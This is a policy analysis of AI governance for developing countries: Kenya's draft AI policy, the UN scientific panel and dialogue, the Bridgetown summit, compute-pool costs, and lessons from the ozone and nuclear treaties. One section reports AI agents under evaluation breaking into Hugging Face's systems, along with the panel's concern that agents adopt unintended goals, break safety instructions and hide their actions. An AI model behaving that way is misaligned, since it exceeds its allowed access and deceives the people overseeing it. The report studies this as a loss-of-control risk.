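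The draft imposes no legal duties, according to Issaias and Khaoma, lawyers at Bowmans. It sets out changes parliament would have to make to existing laws. The ministry had meant to finish the policy by June (Chepkorir, 2026, *Kenya Begins Drafting National AI and Emerging Technologies Policy*), but it opened the public consultation only on 21 July and closed it two weeks later.

The larger obstacle is money. Capital FM's *Kenya moves to regulate AI, but who will call the shots?* (2026) puts the cost of the national AI strategy at about 152 billion shillings over five years, or more than $1 billion. The 2026/27 budget allocates no money specifically to the strategy. Some spending may appear under other headings, but a safety institute cannot hire testers without its own budget.

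Foreign help fills part of the gap. iAfrica reports that the British High Commission supported the drafting of the policy, led by the ministry and KICTANet, a Kenyan technology policy network. The ICT minister, William Kabogo, spoke at the AI conference in Shanghai the day after the WAICO signing, according to The Star (2026). Kenya can seek help from both Britain and China, but donors may be more willing to pay for drafting a policy than for ten years of inspectors' salaries.

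### One regulator or the existing ones

If parliament adopted both plans in full, Kenya would have an AI commissioner, an advisory committee, an AI council, a steering committee and a safety institute, in addition to its existing data protection commissioner and Communications Authority. In December 2026 a government technical committee proposed another framework to counter deepfakes and AI-enabled cyber threats (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*).

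Overlapping regulators take up firms' time and add to the government's salary bill. Suppose a clinic's software recommends the wrong dose and also sends the patient's record to another clinic. The clinic might have to report the leak to the data protection commissioner, the bad advice to a health regulator, and the whole incident to an AI body. All three offices would then need someone who understands the software. A single shared reporting form would save more effort than a new coordinating committee.

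Sandboxes could overlap in the same way. The Communications Authority, whose remit includes telecommunications, cybersecurity and electronic commerce, already has one, which the OECD describes as a way to work more closely with technology firms. The Authority could help a health start-up find a security flaw, but it is the wrong body to judge medical advice. Under the Bill, the AI commissioner would have run separate sandboxes and would also have needed doctors to judge medical advice.

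A single AI regulator has advantages in a country with few specialists. It can put them in one team, give the public one place to complain, and deal with foreign developers on behalf of every ministry. It can also oversee systems that no other regulator covers, such as AI Consult, which Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board decided was outside its remit.

Existing regulators know where AI is used. A central bank has authority over lenders whether they assess borrowers with AI or a spreadsheet, and a health inspector can find out whether clinicians ignore urgent alerts. Ngugi notes that Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 also gives some protection against automated decisions. Working through these regulators would avoid treating every use of AI in a hospital as equally dangerous, since an appointment reminder does not need the same checks as a diagnostic tool.

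Some government offices have no outside regulator with the right powers, which weakens this approach. If Kenya bought software like Telangana's, its data protection commissioner could investigate how the software matched people's records, but restoring a family's benefits would take an independent appeals body.

The Bill contains a useful compromise that got little attention. The commissioner could delegate any power to a regulator set up by an Act of Parliament. A small central team could therefore test software and advise, while health and finance regulators kept the power to inspect and punish. The advisory committee would need changing, because it has seats for the ICT ministry, the data protection commissioner and county governments but none reserved for health or finance regulators. Kenya could extend the health regulator's remit to clinical software without waiting for any of this,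 and that would probably be the cheapest first step.

### Testing for the whole continent

A small central team would still struggle to test foreign models on its own. Orembo proposes a regional institute under the African Union to solve that problem.

A shared institute would save only a modest amount of money. By the rough estimate given earlier for multilingual testing, a set of prompts costs $8,750 per language, and grading costs $3,500 per model. If four East African governments each wrote a Kiswahili test and graded ten models, they would spend $175,000 in total. A shared institute would spend about $44,000 to do this once. The $131,000 saved is hardly enough to justify a new international body.

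The better reasons for governments to share a testing institute are skill and bargaining power. Few governments can keep a permanent team that knows machine learning, medicine and several local languages, and test specialists get better with practice. A developer can also ignore a complaint from Togo's government more easily than one from an institute whose results dozens of governments use to decide what to buy. To gain that bargaining power, member governments would have to agree to use the results in their contracts. The assessment by Qiao and colleagues offers some support for sharing testing, since the three poorer countries it covered were especially weak in technical testing.

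They were also weak in accountability, which is much harder to share. Officials at a regional institute could show that a model gives dangerous advice in Hausa, but a Nigerian authority would still have to stop a hospital from using it. Governments would also argue about where to put the institute, which languages to test first and who pays, and these delays could easily mean that it publishes results for a model that its developer has already retired.

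A research network such as the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI can start sooner because it does not need a treaty, although it had no finished products when it launched in February 2026, only plans. If its members publish a good Kiswahili test, a Kenyan ministry could use it in a contract the next day. But the network has no power to inspect a hospital or make a developer respond, so it would be better suited to supplying a regional institute with tests than to replacing it.

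Kenya may also be able to rely on other countries for frontier testing. Issaias and Khaoma explain that its draft policy would cover foreign providers whose systems people use in Kenya, but let the government recognise equivalent foreign rules. Kenyan officials could then accept another government's tests of whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and spend their own time on performance in Kiswahili, local fraud and clinical mistakes. They would still need access to the foreign results and enough expertise to question them. Without recognition, a small foreign developer might block Kenyan users instead of learning another set of rules.

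The most realistic way for a small state to take part in both frontier safety and diffusion is to rely on one small group of specialists, regulators who already know their sectors, and test results from elsewhere. Two complete sets of national institutions would compete for the same people.

### What gets crowded out

Safety work can take specialists away from more urgent work. If Kenya's few AI specialists spent their time repeating tests already done in London for dangerous biological knowledge, there might be nobody left to check the software in a county hospital. A donor's interest in frontier risks could make this more likely, because money for experts on those risks doesn't automatically pay for people to check hospital software.

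The evidence from 2026 leans towards governments promoting adoption at the expense of safety. All thirteen strategies that Iluobe and Selvan rated put a high emphasis on development, but six put little on safety. The Kenyan Senate's technology committee rejected the AI Bill largely to protect young companies. Yet the strategy meant to promote adoption has no dedicated budget either.

Governments could reduce the conflict by spending part of their adoption budgets on testing. Kenya's strategy would cost an average of about 30 billion shillings a year if fully funded. Setting aside 1% would provide roughly 300 million shillings a year, or more than $2 million, for local tests and incident follow-up. That is about five times the earlier estimate for writing safety tests in 50 languages. The amount would grow as the government bought more AI, so testing would take little money from clinics and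 schools in the early years, when purchases were small.

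## The United Nations dialogue and the Bridgetown safety summit

Kenya's draft policy would let officials accept another government's tests of frontier models, but it cannot give Kenya a say in what those tests cover. The United Nations is trying to give every country a say through a scientific panel and an annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. On 23 November 2026, it held a summit on AI safety with the government of Barbados, an island country with fewer than 300,000 people and no frontier developer. Speakers there wanted a single plan that included both rules for developers and help for countries that import AI.

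### A panel to study AI and a forum to discuss it

The General Assembly created the panel and the dialogue in August 2025 without a vote. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. One of its two co-chairs must come from a developing country. Its members include Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the Nairobi trial, and Balaraman Ravindran, who co-chaired the New Delhi summit's working group on safe AI. The panel reviews existing research and publishes an annual report and shorter briefs, but may not prescribe policy.

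The dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. Governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups discuss seven topics there, including safe AI, capacity gaps and open models, but they have no power to adopt rules. Neither the dialogue nor the UN's scientific panel on AI deals with military AI. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support both from existing resources and invited voluntary donations, partly so that people from developing countries could afford to attend.

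The consensus broke when the Assembly appointed the panel's members, for terms starting in February 2026. The United States requested a recorded vote and voted against the appointments. United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* gives the result as 117 to 2, with Paraguay the only other country against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian member's links with state institutions. The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach" of the organisation's mandate. Although the United States was nearly alone in its opposition, most frontier developers are American, so a UN body that wants to examine their models needs Washington's cooperation.

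### Separate sessions for capacity and safety

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* counts more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. Secretary-General António Guterres has said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI before. That is hard to take literally, because it would mean only 52 of them had. Ninety countries endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February, and at least 60 of those must have been in Geneva, even if all 30 countries that were absent had endorsed it. The dialogue did reach more countries than earlier summits, but probably by less than his figure implies.

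The organisers sorted the seven topics into four clusters. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* schedules the capacity-building session for the first afternoon, at the same time as the one on AI's social and economic effects. The safety session is the next morning, at the same time as the one on human rights. A country that sent one AI specialist could therefore attend both the capacity-building and safety sessions, but would have to choose between safety and human rights.

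This division separated some questions that belong together. The draft put open models in the capacity cluster because they help countries that cannot build their own. But an official from Togo deciding whether to run one also needs to know how easily someone could remove its safeguards, a topic for the safety session. The programme did include a closing session, the "Dialogue of Dialogues", to connect the clusters with each other and with work elsewhere.

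The clusters also reflected different priorities. Organisations and individuals sent more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting. According to IT-Online, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The submissions were voluntary, so the ranking is not a representative poll, and it does not separate groups in developing countries from those in developed ones. The governments' priority fits the African strategies that Iluobe and Selvan rated, all of which emphasised development.

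Civil society groups raised both subjects. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the concentration of power in a few technology companies and the lack of capacity in Global South countries among these groups' long-standing concerns. Groups in developing countries have also made more specific requests. Indian groups want a public audit of the Telangana government's welfare software, which the state could grant without any help from the UN dialogue. But the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is planning multilingual tests that would be much more useful if developers had to respond to the results.

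The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published their summary in September. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw agreement in four areas: AI's promise for development, the need to invest in closing divides, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for international cooperation. None of the four is about testing frontier models, although safety had its own session. As in New Delhi, governments discussed frontier safety but found it easier to agree on other things.

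The United Nations also has a body that comes closer to a separate track for AI diffusion. On 2 July its telecommunications agency, the ITU, helped launch the AI for Good Global Commission, whose roughly 44 members include heads of state and technology executives. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the commission's priority is the 2.2 billion people still offline. Connecting them does not depend on how anyone tests frontier models, so a separate body makes sense for that job.

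### Who is able to test an imported model

Testing is harder to assign to one track. In its July report, the United Nations panel says evaluators must examine the whole deployed system, which includes the model, its tools, its setting and its users. By that standard, a laboratory in London cannot fully test an assistant for Nairobi's clinics because it lacks their clinicians and patients, and the clinics cannot fully test it alone because they cannot look inside the model.

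The panel finds that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them. They depend on systems that they cannot build, inspect or audit. The panel suggests creating national and regional safety institutes and lending technical specialists to regulators.

Countries are just as unequally prepared to respond when something goes wrong. In Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026), Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technology, cites World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The World Bank classes about 25 countries as low-income, so most of them have no team. If London's institute found that a new model could break into a common type of tax software, its warning to Malawi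 might not reach anyone who could act on it.

### Three routes to capacity

The panel published a brief on AI capacity the day before the Bridgetown summit. It describes three routes to that capacity, which a country can combine: using existing systems, running or adapting open models, and building its own (Xinhua, *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity*, 2026). Each route leaves a country dependent on others in a different way.

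| Route | What the country controls | What it still needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| Use an existing system | Where and how people use it | Continued access, and repairs to the model |
| Run or adapt an open model | Its own copy, its data and the timing of updates | A good model to start from, and usually imported or rented chips |
| Build its own | The design and training as well | Usually imported chips, and often foreign tools |

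Penda took the first route with AI Consult, and a firm that runs a downloaded DeepSeek model takes the second. The third route does not require a frontier model. The panel thinks a country can gain expertise and benefits from a narrow system built for one task, and it describes the national productivity gains from frontier models as still uncertain.

The panel says countries that work this way can "sidestep many AI risks". That is true of some risks, such as a foreign supplier suddenly cutting off a service. But Telangana's software was a narrow system from an Indian company, and poor families still lost their rations because of it. A country's choice of approach also doesn't affect what other people do with frontier models. The panel recognises this and wants effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment.

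The brief's advice on what to fund first is more useful. The panel finds that data and the rules for managing it can be reused more than anything else a country buys, yet attract the least investment. For example, a set of Kiswahili medical conversations could help adapt this year's model and test next year's, and could remain useful after both are obsolete. The panel adds that a country can adapt a language model at modest cost by using an open model, rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

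### An accident before release

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating got into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that runs a website where developers around the world share models and data. (An agent is an AI system that can plan and carry out a task with little supervision.) The panel's first brief, in September, was about the incident.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) explains that researchers had long warned of three conditions that together could lead to loss of control: an AI system has a goal its developers did not intend, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. All three were present. The panel's most immediate lesson is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel worries more that current training methods can produce agents that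 adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

People stopped the agents, but the panel does not take this as assurance that people could stop more capable ones. It also does not predict a severe loss of control. Its evidence is strongest on the incident itself, and it separates that evidence from its discussion of what might happen later.

The incident is relevant to countries that import AI because it happened without any customer deploying anything. The agents were still under evaluation, so a procurement contract in Nairobi or a health regulator in Dhaka would not have affected them. Hugging Face is also one of the main places people download open-weight models from, so a serious breach there could reach ministries and start-ups that had chosen open models to avoid depending on American developers. Nothing in the panel's account suggests that this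 happened in July, but the panel warns that a local failure could spread across borders.

Better security at the developer could have prevented the breach, and a frontier safety rule could require it. The rule would have to cover testing as well as release, because one that applied only to products on sale would have taken effect too late. An importing country could itself prepare to respond. It would need someone to receive a warning, find out which public bodies had downloaded affected files, and isolate their systems. A developer's duty to report an incident and a poor country's ability to act on the report are both necessary.

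### What the Bridgetown summit asked for

More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society took part in the Bridgetown summit, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. The organisers had not planned a negotiated text. Guterres used the summit to propose a multilateral framework for managing AI risk. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists the framework's six elements. He did not say who would carry out each one, so the second column below is an inference.

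| Element | Who would mainly have to act |
|---|---|
| Shared safety measures | Developers |
| Common approaches to testing | Developers and testing bodies |
| Clear safeguards and standards | Developers, and governments that set the standards |
| Basic transparency requirements | Developers |
| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Developers, who must give access, and outside evaluators |
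| Support so that every country can apply the rest | Richer governments, companies and funders |

The first five elements would mostly put duties on developers, and the last would help states. Guterres wants openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from each other's. He also wants test results that countries can compare, and a way for each country to check whether a system works safely in local conditions. He accepts that no single approach will suit every country. Gill expects governments to use the framework to build their own safety institutions, and describes it as neither a treaty nor regulation. The framework is close to linked tracks, since rules would differ between countries while tests and incident reports would be shared.

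Guterres's timetable is less clear. Grenada Chronicle's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight* (2026) quotes him asking governments to develop the framework "within the next year". At the close of the summit, he asked them to begin discussions, which could start soon and still take years to produce a framework.

The summit's own document, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, puts more weight on support for states. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports three other requests from participants:

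1. Support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.
2. Stronger institutions for managing AI risks and responding to them, particularly in the Global South.
3. Basic computing power for every country, through regional pools of GPUs that governments, businesses and philanthropies would pay for together.

The request about human control built on earlier efforts. By 20 November, 32 states and the European Commission had signed a call by Norway and Finland for the control of frontier models. A second call, from Paris, had the support of 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders by the day of the summit. President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed requiring companies to accept the Paris call's principles before they can sell in a market. Barbados could not impose that condition alone, because losing so few customers would barely affect a developer,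 but it could do so alongside the European Union.

In Geneva in July, Tanner and colleagues report, Guterres called for "locked-in access" for developing countries. The six elements listed in November do not provide it. They include help for these countries with applying safety measures, but no protection if a developer or government withholds a model. This leaves Pakistan's objection about gatekeeping unanswered. The framework would be more attractive to importing countries if it included notice periods and early fixes for their cyber agencies.

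### Liability and a right to cut off a model

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted firmer duties than the framework contains. allAfrica reports that, when asked at the summit, she agreed that a frontier company should have to compensate a Barbadian bank if one of the company's agents broke into it. She also agreed that her government needed a "kill switch" to disconnect a model in an emergency, and argued that a buyer must be "capable of saying, that's it. No more".

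Washington showed in June that it has such a switch, and Mottley wants the importing country to have one as well. For a model that a ministry buys over the internet, this mostly requires a contractual right to stop using it without a penalty, control over the accounts that connect the ministry's systems to it, and a plan for working without it. A hospital with no backup might leave a faulty system running because turning it off would be worse.

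A switch in Bridgetown would not stop a model that a criminal runs in another country. It would not stop copies of an open-weight model either, although the government could order public bodies to stop using their copies.

Making liability a condition of sale would also miss some of the cases it should cover. If the agent that hacked the bank belonged to a company with no customers in Barbados, there would be no sale to attach conditions to. The bank would need a law that made the developer liable to people who are not its customers, and a court order it could enforce where the developer has money. Caribbean governments could ask large suppliers to accept the authority of local courts and carry insurance, but they would depend on American or European courts, or on an international agreement, to reach developers that sell nothing in the region.

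Mottley's two demands would still be useful together. Having to pay for damage would give developers a reason to secure their tests, including those they run before they have any customers, and governments that could disconnect a system quickly would reduce the damage.

### What a shared pool of processors would cost

The summit set no size or budget for the regional pools, so this rough estimate of their scale assumes that 15 countries share 500 H100-class chips. The prices below are also assumptions, and real prices vary widely between suppliers and countries.

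- At $30,000 each, the chips cost $15 million.
- Servers, networking, storage, cooling and a building cost about as much again, which brings the total to $30 million.
- Each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, electricity costs about $1.2 million a year.
- Twenty staff at $40,000 each cost $800,000 a year.

The pool would cost $40 million over five years, or $8 million a year. Each country's share would be a little over $530,000 a year, which most governments could afford but several could not.

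Five hundred chips would increase the number available to researchers and developers across Africa by more than half, based on Gill's estimate of the current number. The pool could hold at most 27 copies of Kimi K3. It would be too small to train a model near the frontier, but its users could adapt smaller models and test open ones.

Renting might be cheaper at first. Renting 500 chips all year at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $11 million, compared with $8 million for the pool. But a country pays for rented chips only when it uses them, so the pool saves money only if its chips are busy about three-quarters of the time. A new pool with few trained users would probably be used less than that.

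The United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) recommends that the countries with the weakest infrastructure supplement a small amount of local computing power with cloud services. That seems sensible, because the local machines could hold health or tax records that should not leave the country and keep a few services running if a foreign supplier withdrew. Some regional schemes also address exchange rates, a problem for any ministry that rents computing power in dollars. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) notes that Africa's AI factory initiative prices its services in local currencies.

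Safety testing is also limited less by a shortage of chips than by a shortage of people who speak the language and can write the questions and grade the answers. Putting a few thousand questions to a model takes little computing power. By the earlier estimate, test sets in 50 languages would cost about $440,000, roughly 1% of the cost of the pool. If donors can pay for only one at first, the tests are the better purchase, and the panel's finding on data also supports funding them first.

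### A fund without money

Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building, which could pay for both. The idea goes back to September 2024, when a UN advisory body recommended a fund to "put a floor under the AI divide". In July 2025 Guterres set out ways to finance it, all of them voluntary. The fund was still a proposal in November 2026.

His 2025 report sorts countries into five tiers, from those with hardly any AI capacity to those that build leading models. Countries in the lowest tier need a minimum of computing power, data and skills, plus the ability to reuse models that others have trained. Private investors are unlikely to provide these because the expected returns are too low. The report therefore proposes funding them through aid, philanthropy and the countries' own taxes, and reserves more ambitious kinds of finance for countries with larger digital economies. It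 also reports that 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024, so a fund might have to start by paying for officials who can decide what to ask for.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* objects that money would not necessarily bring control. A country can build data centres through its own firms and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Microsoft's or Amazon's cloud services and OpenAI's models. The objection is fair, because a fund that mainly bought such services could subsidise the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset. The objection applies much less to spending on test sets, local data and inspectors, which stay useful whichever company supplies the model.

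### Enforcement and American support

Mottley's main argument for joining the two tracks is that safety and inclusion are inseparable. She told the summit that a state cannot protect its people if it cannot understand and regulate AI systems. The Hugging Face incident and the missing response teams both support her argument, but they don't show whether the United Nations can deliver what she wants.

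Chatham House thinks the UN process cannot impose binding limits on the United States or China. A White House adviser did speak in Geneva about adoption and economic growth, and the organisers in Bridgetown expected a senior American diplomat, but the administration prefers arrangements it controls. In September, President Donald Trump hosted technology executives who agreed to a voluntary safety code. Under an order he signed in June, developers can choose to give the federal government access to a new frontier model for up to 30 days before release. American officials may therefore examine a model up to 30 days before it is sold in countries such as Barbados, and they have no duty to share what they learn.

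The United States also has money for cooperation on its own terms. It leads Pax Silica, a group of 24 signatories that aims to secure supplies of chips, AI and minerals. The group's fund plans three grants of $1 million to $50 million each for work such as tracking shipments, and the largest could pay for the pool of 500 chips for five years. Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization, which suggests that a government can take part in several schemes while it waits to see which ones provide funding.

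If governments treat the framework as one package, US opposition to independent oversight of American companies could also delay the fund, even though work such as writing a medical test in Hausa does not need US consent. Governments could avoid this by starting the fund without the rules for developers. Donors might then pay for training and do nothing more, leaving countries with testers whose findings no developer has to answer. Donors could reduce that risk by funding tests on the condition that developers whose models the fund pays for respond to the results.

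Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, told the summit by video that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". He also said that diffusion needed to speed up, especially in the Global South. Microsoft would profit from faster diffusion, but the two statements are compatible. Guterres's demand that models should not advance faster than people's ability to control them is about new capabilities, whereas a clinic in Bridgetown can adopt a model that testers have already studied for a year. Faster diffusion becomes a safety problem when institutions adopt systems before anyone has checked them locally, for example if a ministry bought a system that nobody had tried in Caribbean creoles.

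Much now depends on the next Secretary-General. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and on the day of the summit the United Nations had not chosen his successor. A new Secretary-General cannot abolish the dialogue, because the Assembly created it, but could easily neglect it. Participants in a discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise pointed out that the dialogue has a mandate for only one more meeting, while the panel's members serve until 2029. That meeting is due in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) predicts that this will be difficult, because including every country gives a forum legitimacy but also makes agreement harder.

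Costa Rica made the most practical suggestion in Geneva, that willing countries agree by 2027 on the minimum they need to understand each other's work. According to Chatham House, that could mean common terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documents, compatible incident reports and multilingual tests. None of this requires a new fund or needs the United States to sign. Such an agreement would let an official in Barbados read test results from Kenya or an incident report from South Korea and know what they meant for a local hospital.

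## The ozone and nuclear treaties: control combined with assistance

Two treaties that combine rules for dangerous technology with help for poorer countries have lasted long enough to judge. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons without denying countries nuclear power or nuclear medicine. AI proposals borrow from both, but the two treaties use assistance in very different ways.

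### Later deadlines and a fund to meet them

In the 1980s rich countries used most of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. Developing countries used little, but their use could grow because most of their people did not yet own a refrigerator. China and India stayed out of the treaty at first, and could have cancelled much of its benefit by expanding their own CFC industries. They joined after other governments agreed in 1990 to pay for the switch away from CFCs.

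Developing countries took on nearly the same duties as rich ones but got more time, apart from small allowances for essential uses and repairs.

| Chemicals | Most rich countries | Most developing countries |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs | End by 1996 | End by 2010 |
| HCFCs, a substitute that does less damage to ozone | End by 2020 | End by 2030 |
| HFCs, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate | 10% cut in 2019, 85% by 2036 | Freeze in 2024, 80% cut by 2045 |

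The HFC dates come from the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which gave India, Pakistan and several Gulf states until 2028 to freeze HFC use. A developing country originally qualified for later deadlines if it used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person a year. China qualified despite its size and still does.

The Multilateral Fund pays developing countries' "agreed incremental costs", the extra costs of complying. If a refrigerator factory in Cairo needs new equipment to handle a different gas, the fund can pay for the conversion but not for an expansion the owner wanted anyway. It also pays for a small ozone office in each government and trains technicians and customs officers.

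Developing countries share control of the fund with donors. Its executive committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from other countries, and its 2026 chair comes from Lesotho, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff. If the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and a majority within each group. Every three years, an expert panel estimates what developing countries need in order to comply, and governments then negotiate the budget.

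Countries have a strong reason to join the ozone treaty, because members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside it. Donors have obligations too. A developing country that cannot comply because money or technology failed to arrive can notify the other members, who must then decide what to do and cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it in the meantime.

### What the money achieved

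The Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change* reports that the fund had approved $4.49 billion by 2025 and paid out $3.90 billion. Both 35-year totals are less than the $5 billion proposed for India's national AI effort in a single year. The money has supported more than 10,000 projects in 144 countries, and developing countries have completely phased out CFCs. Worldwide, governments have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances.

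Compliance with the newer HFC rules also looks good so far. The Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) finds that almost all members met their first targets and that world HFC production and consumption peaked in 2023. By November 2026, 176 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

The fund was only partly responsible for the treaty's success. Chemical companies also developed substitutes, and the trade ban made staying out expensive. But by paying for what the treaty required, the fund removed the best excuse for missing a deadline.

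Governments also do not have to rely entirely on one another's reports, because scientists can measure the gases in the atmosphere. They have found more HFC-23, a very powerful greenhouse gas, than reported emissions can explain. Ending such a discrepancy is harder than finding it. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the treaty's members encouraged governments to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more research, but they could not agree on terms for new monitoring stations, many of them in the Global South (the Ozone Secretariat gives a summary).

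The same meeting set the fund's budget for 2027 to 2029 at $695 million, down from $965 million for the previous three years. Only $360 million of the $695 million is new money. During the talks, allAfrica reported that the expert panel had estimated the need at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion. The agreed budget is between 41% and 57% of that estimate.

Projects may not run short of money immediately, because the new budget allows about $232 million a year and the Multilateral Fund approved only $138 million in 2025. But approvals are rising, and one committee meeting in July 2026 approved $111 million, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Landmark decisions define the 98th meeting of the Executive Committee* (2026). Even a successful fund with a regular budget process can get much less than its own experts recommend.

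The fund also sends most of its money to countries with the most chemicals to replace. Of the approvals sorted by country type, low-volume users received about $350 million and the others $3.7 billion. That makes sense for protecting the ozone layer, but an AI fund that allocated money by contribution to frontier risk would send very little to Malawi.

### The nuclear bargain

The NPT lets the five members that tested nuclear weapons before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) keep them while negotiating towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire any and accept inspections. In return, they keep the right to civilian nuclear technology, and members able to share it promise to do so.

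The ozone treaty gives developing countries extra time to comply, after which their duties are nearly equal to those of developed countries. The NPT's inequality has no end date, and countries without nuclear weapons have complained for decades that the five recognized nuclear powers have not disarmed. Pakistan has a similar worry about gatekeeping in AI.

One of the two main tasks of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which is older than the treaty, is to check that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. These checks are called safeguards. A government declares how much uranium or plutonium it has and where. Inspectors compare the declaration with operating records, weigh and sample the material, and use seals and cameras that show whether anything has moved between visits. The agency treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, so it designs inspections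 to detect a loss of that size. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed Iraq's secret weapons programme, many countries also agreed to give inspectors access beyond declared sites.

Through its other task, technical cooperation, the agency supplies training, experts and equipment. A country might get help treating cancer with radiotherapy, breeding hardier crops, controlling insect pests or planning a nuclear power station. Countries don't have to join the NPT to receive this help. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons and never signed the treaty, belongs to the agency and receives assistance.

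### Required dues and voluntary gifts

Member countries must pay dues to the agency's regular budget, whose largest item is safeguards. They pay for most technical cooperation through a separate voluntary fund. In 2024 the agency received €423.3 million in required dues, according to the IAEA, while the voluntary fund's target was €96 million. IAEA records show that 111 of the 177 member countries paid their full share of that target, 16 paid part and 50 paid nothing. The IAEA's *Technical Cooperation Fund Allocation for 2025* (2024) raised the target by only €2 million.

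Developing countries have long wanted more secure budget funding for assistance. In June 2026 the G77 and China (2026), their main negotiating bloc, asked the agency's board to keep supporting a project on new kinds of reactor from the regular budget. Donors have a different complaint. The EEAS, the European Union's diplomatic service, wants clearer priorities and measurable evidence that projects work and have lasting benefits.

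Required dues do not guarantee reliable funding. In 2023 governments paid so late that the agency faced its worst cash shortage, which created uncertainty for both the regular programme and technical cooperation (IAEA). APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources* explains that years of frozen budgets also pushed the agency towards voluntary payments for other work. Some governments insisted on a small regular budget but paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. This system gives a country that needs radiotherapy machines less influence over the agency's priorities than a country that can pay for extra inspections.

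Putting nuclear inspections and assistance in one agency has therefore not given them equal support. The ozone fund's donors can see that its grants reduce the chemicals they worry about. Cancer clinics are valuable, but they do not help inspectors find missing plutonium, so governments worried about weapons can fund inspections and neglect the clinics.

### When assistance helps the wrong project

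Critics have also argued that civilian assistance spreads the means to build weapons. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada provided the reactor directly, rather than through the IAEA, and India was outside the NPT, so the test is weak evidence about the agency's own projects. But the test made supplier countries much more careful, and they formed a group to coordinate their export rules.

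The weapons risk from nuclear assistance depends on the kind of help. A reactor or a fuel-processing plant might produce material for a bomb, but a radiotherapy machine does not. Training is harder to classify because a physicist trained for civilian work can later join a weapons program.

Cutting off help has proved a weak punishment. In 2006 the United Nations Security Council limited the agency's technical cooperation with Iran to food, farming, medicine, safety and other humanitarian purposes. The agency's board suspended all or part of 22 projects the next year, but Iran kept enriching uranium. Losing a few million dollars in aid was unlikely to make the government give up a programme it considered a national priority. The Council was still sensible to exempt medicine, since stopping cancer treatment would have punished patients for their government's decision.

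### What AI proposals would trade

Most AI proposals on this model come under the heading of benefit sharing, which means deliberately spreading AI's gains between countries. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, identify three things that countries with frontier developers could share:

1. The resources for building AI, such as chips, data and training.
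2. Access to finished models.
3. Some of the money that AI earns.

Some proposals would make access to AI conditional on joining international safety agreements. One is inspired by Atoms for Peace, the 1950s American programme that offered other countries civilian nuclear technology. Members of the alliance would commit to developing AI safely and to keeping high-risk frontier models from non-members.

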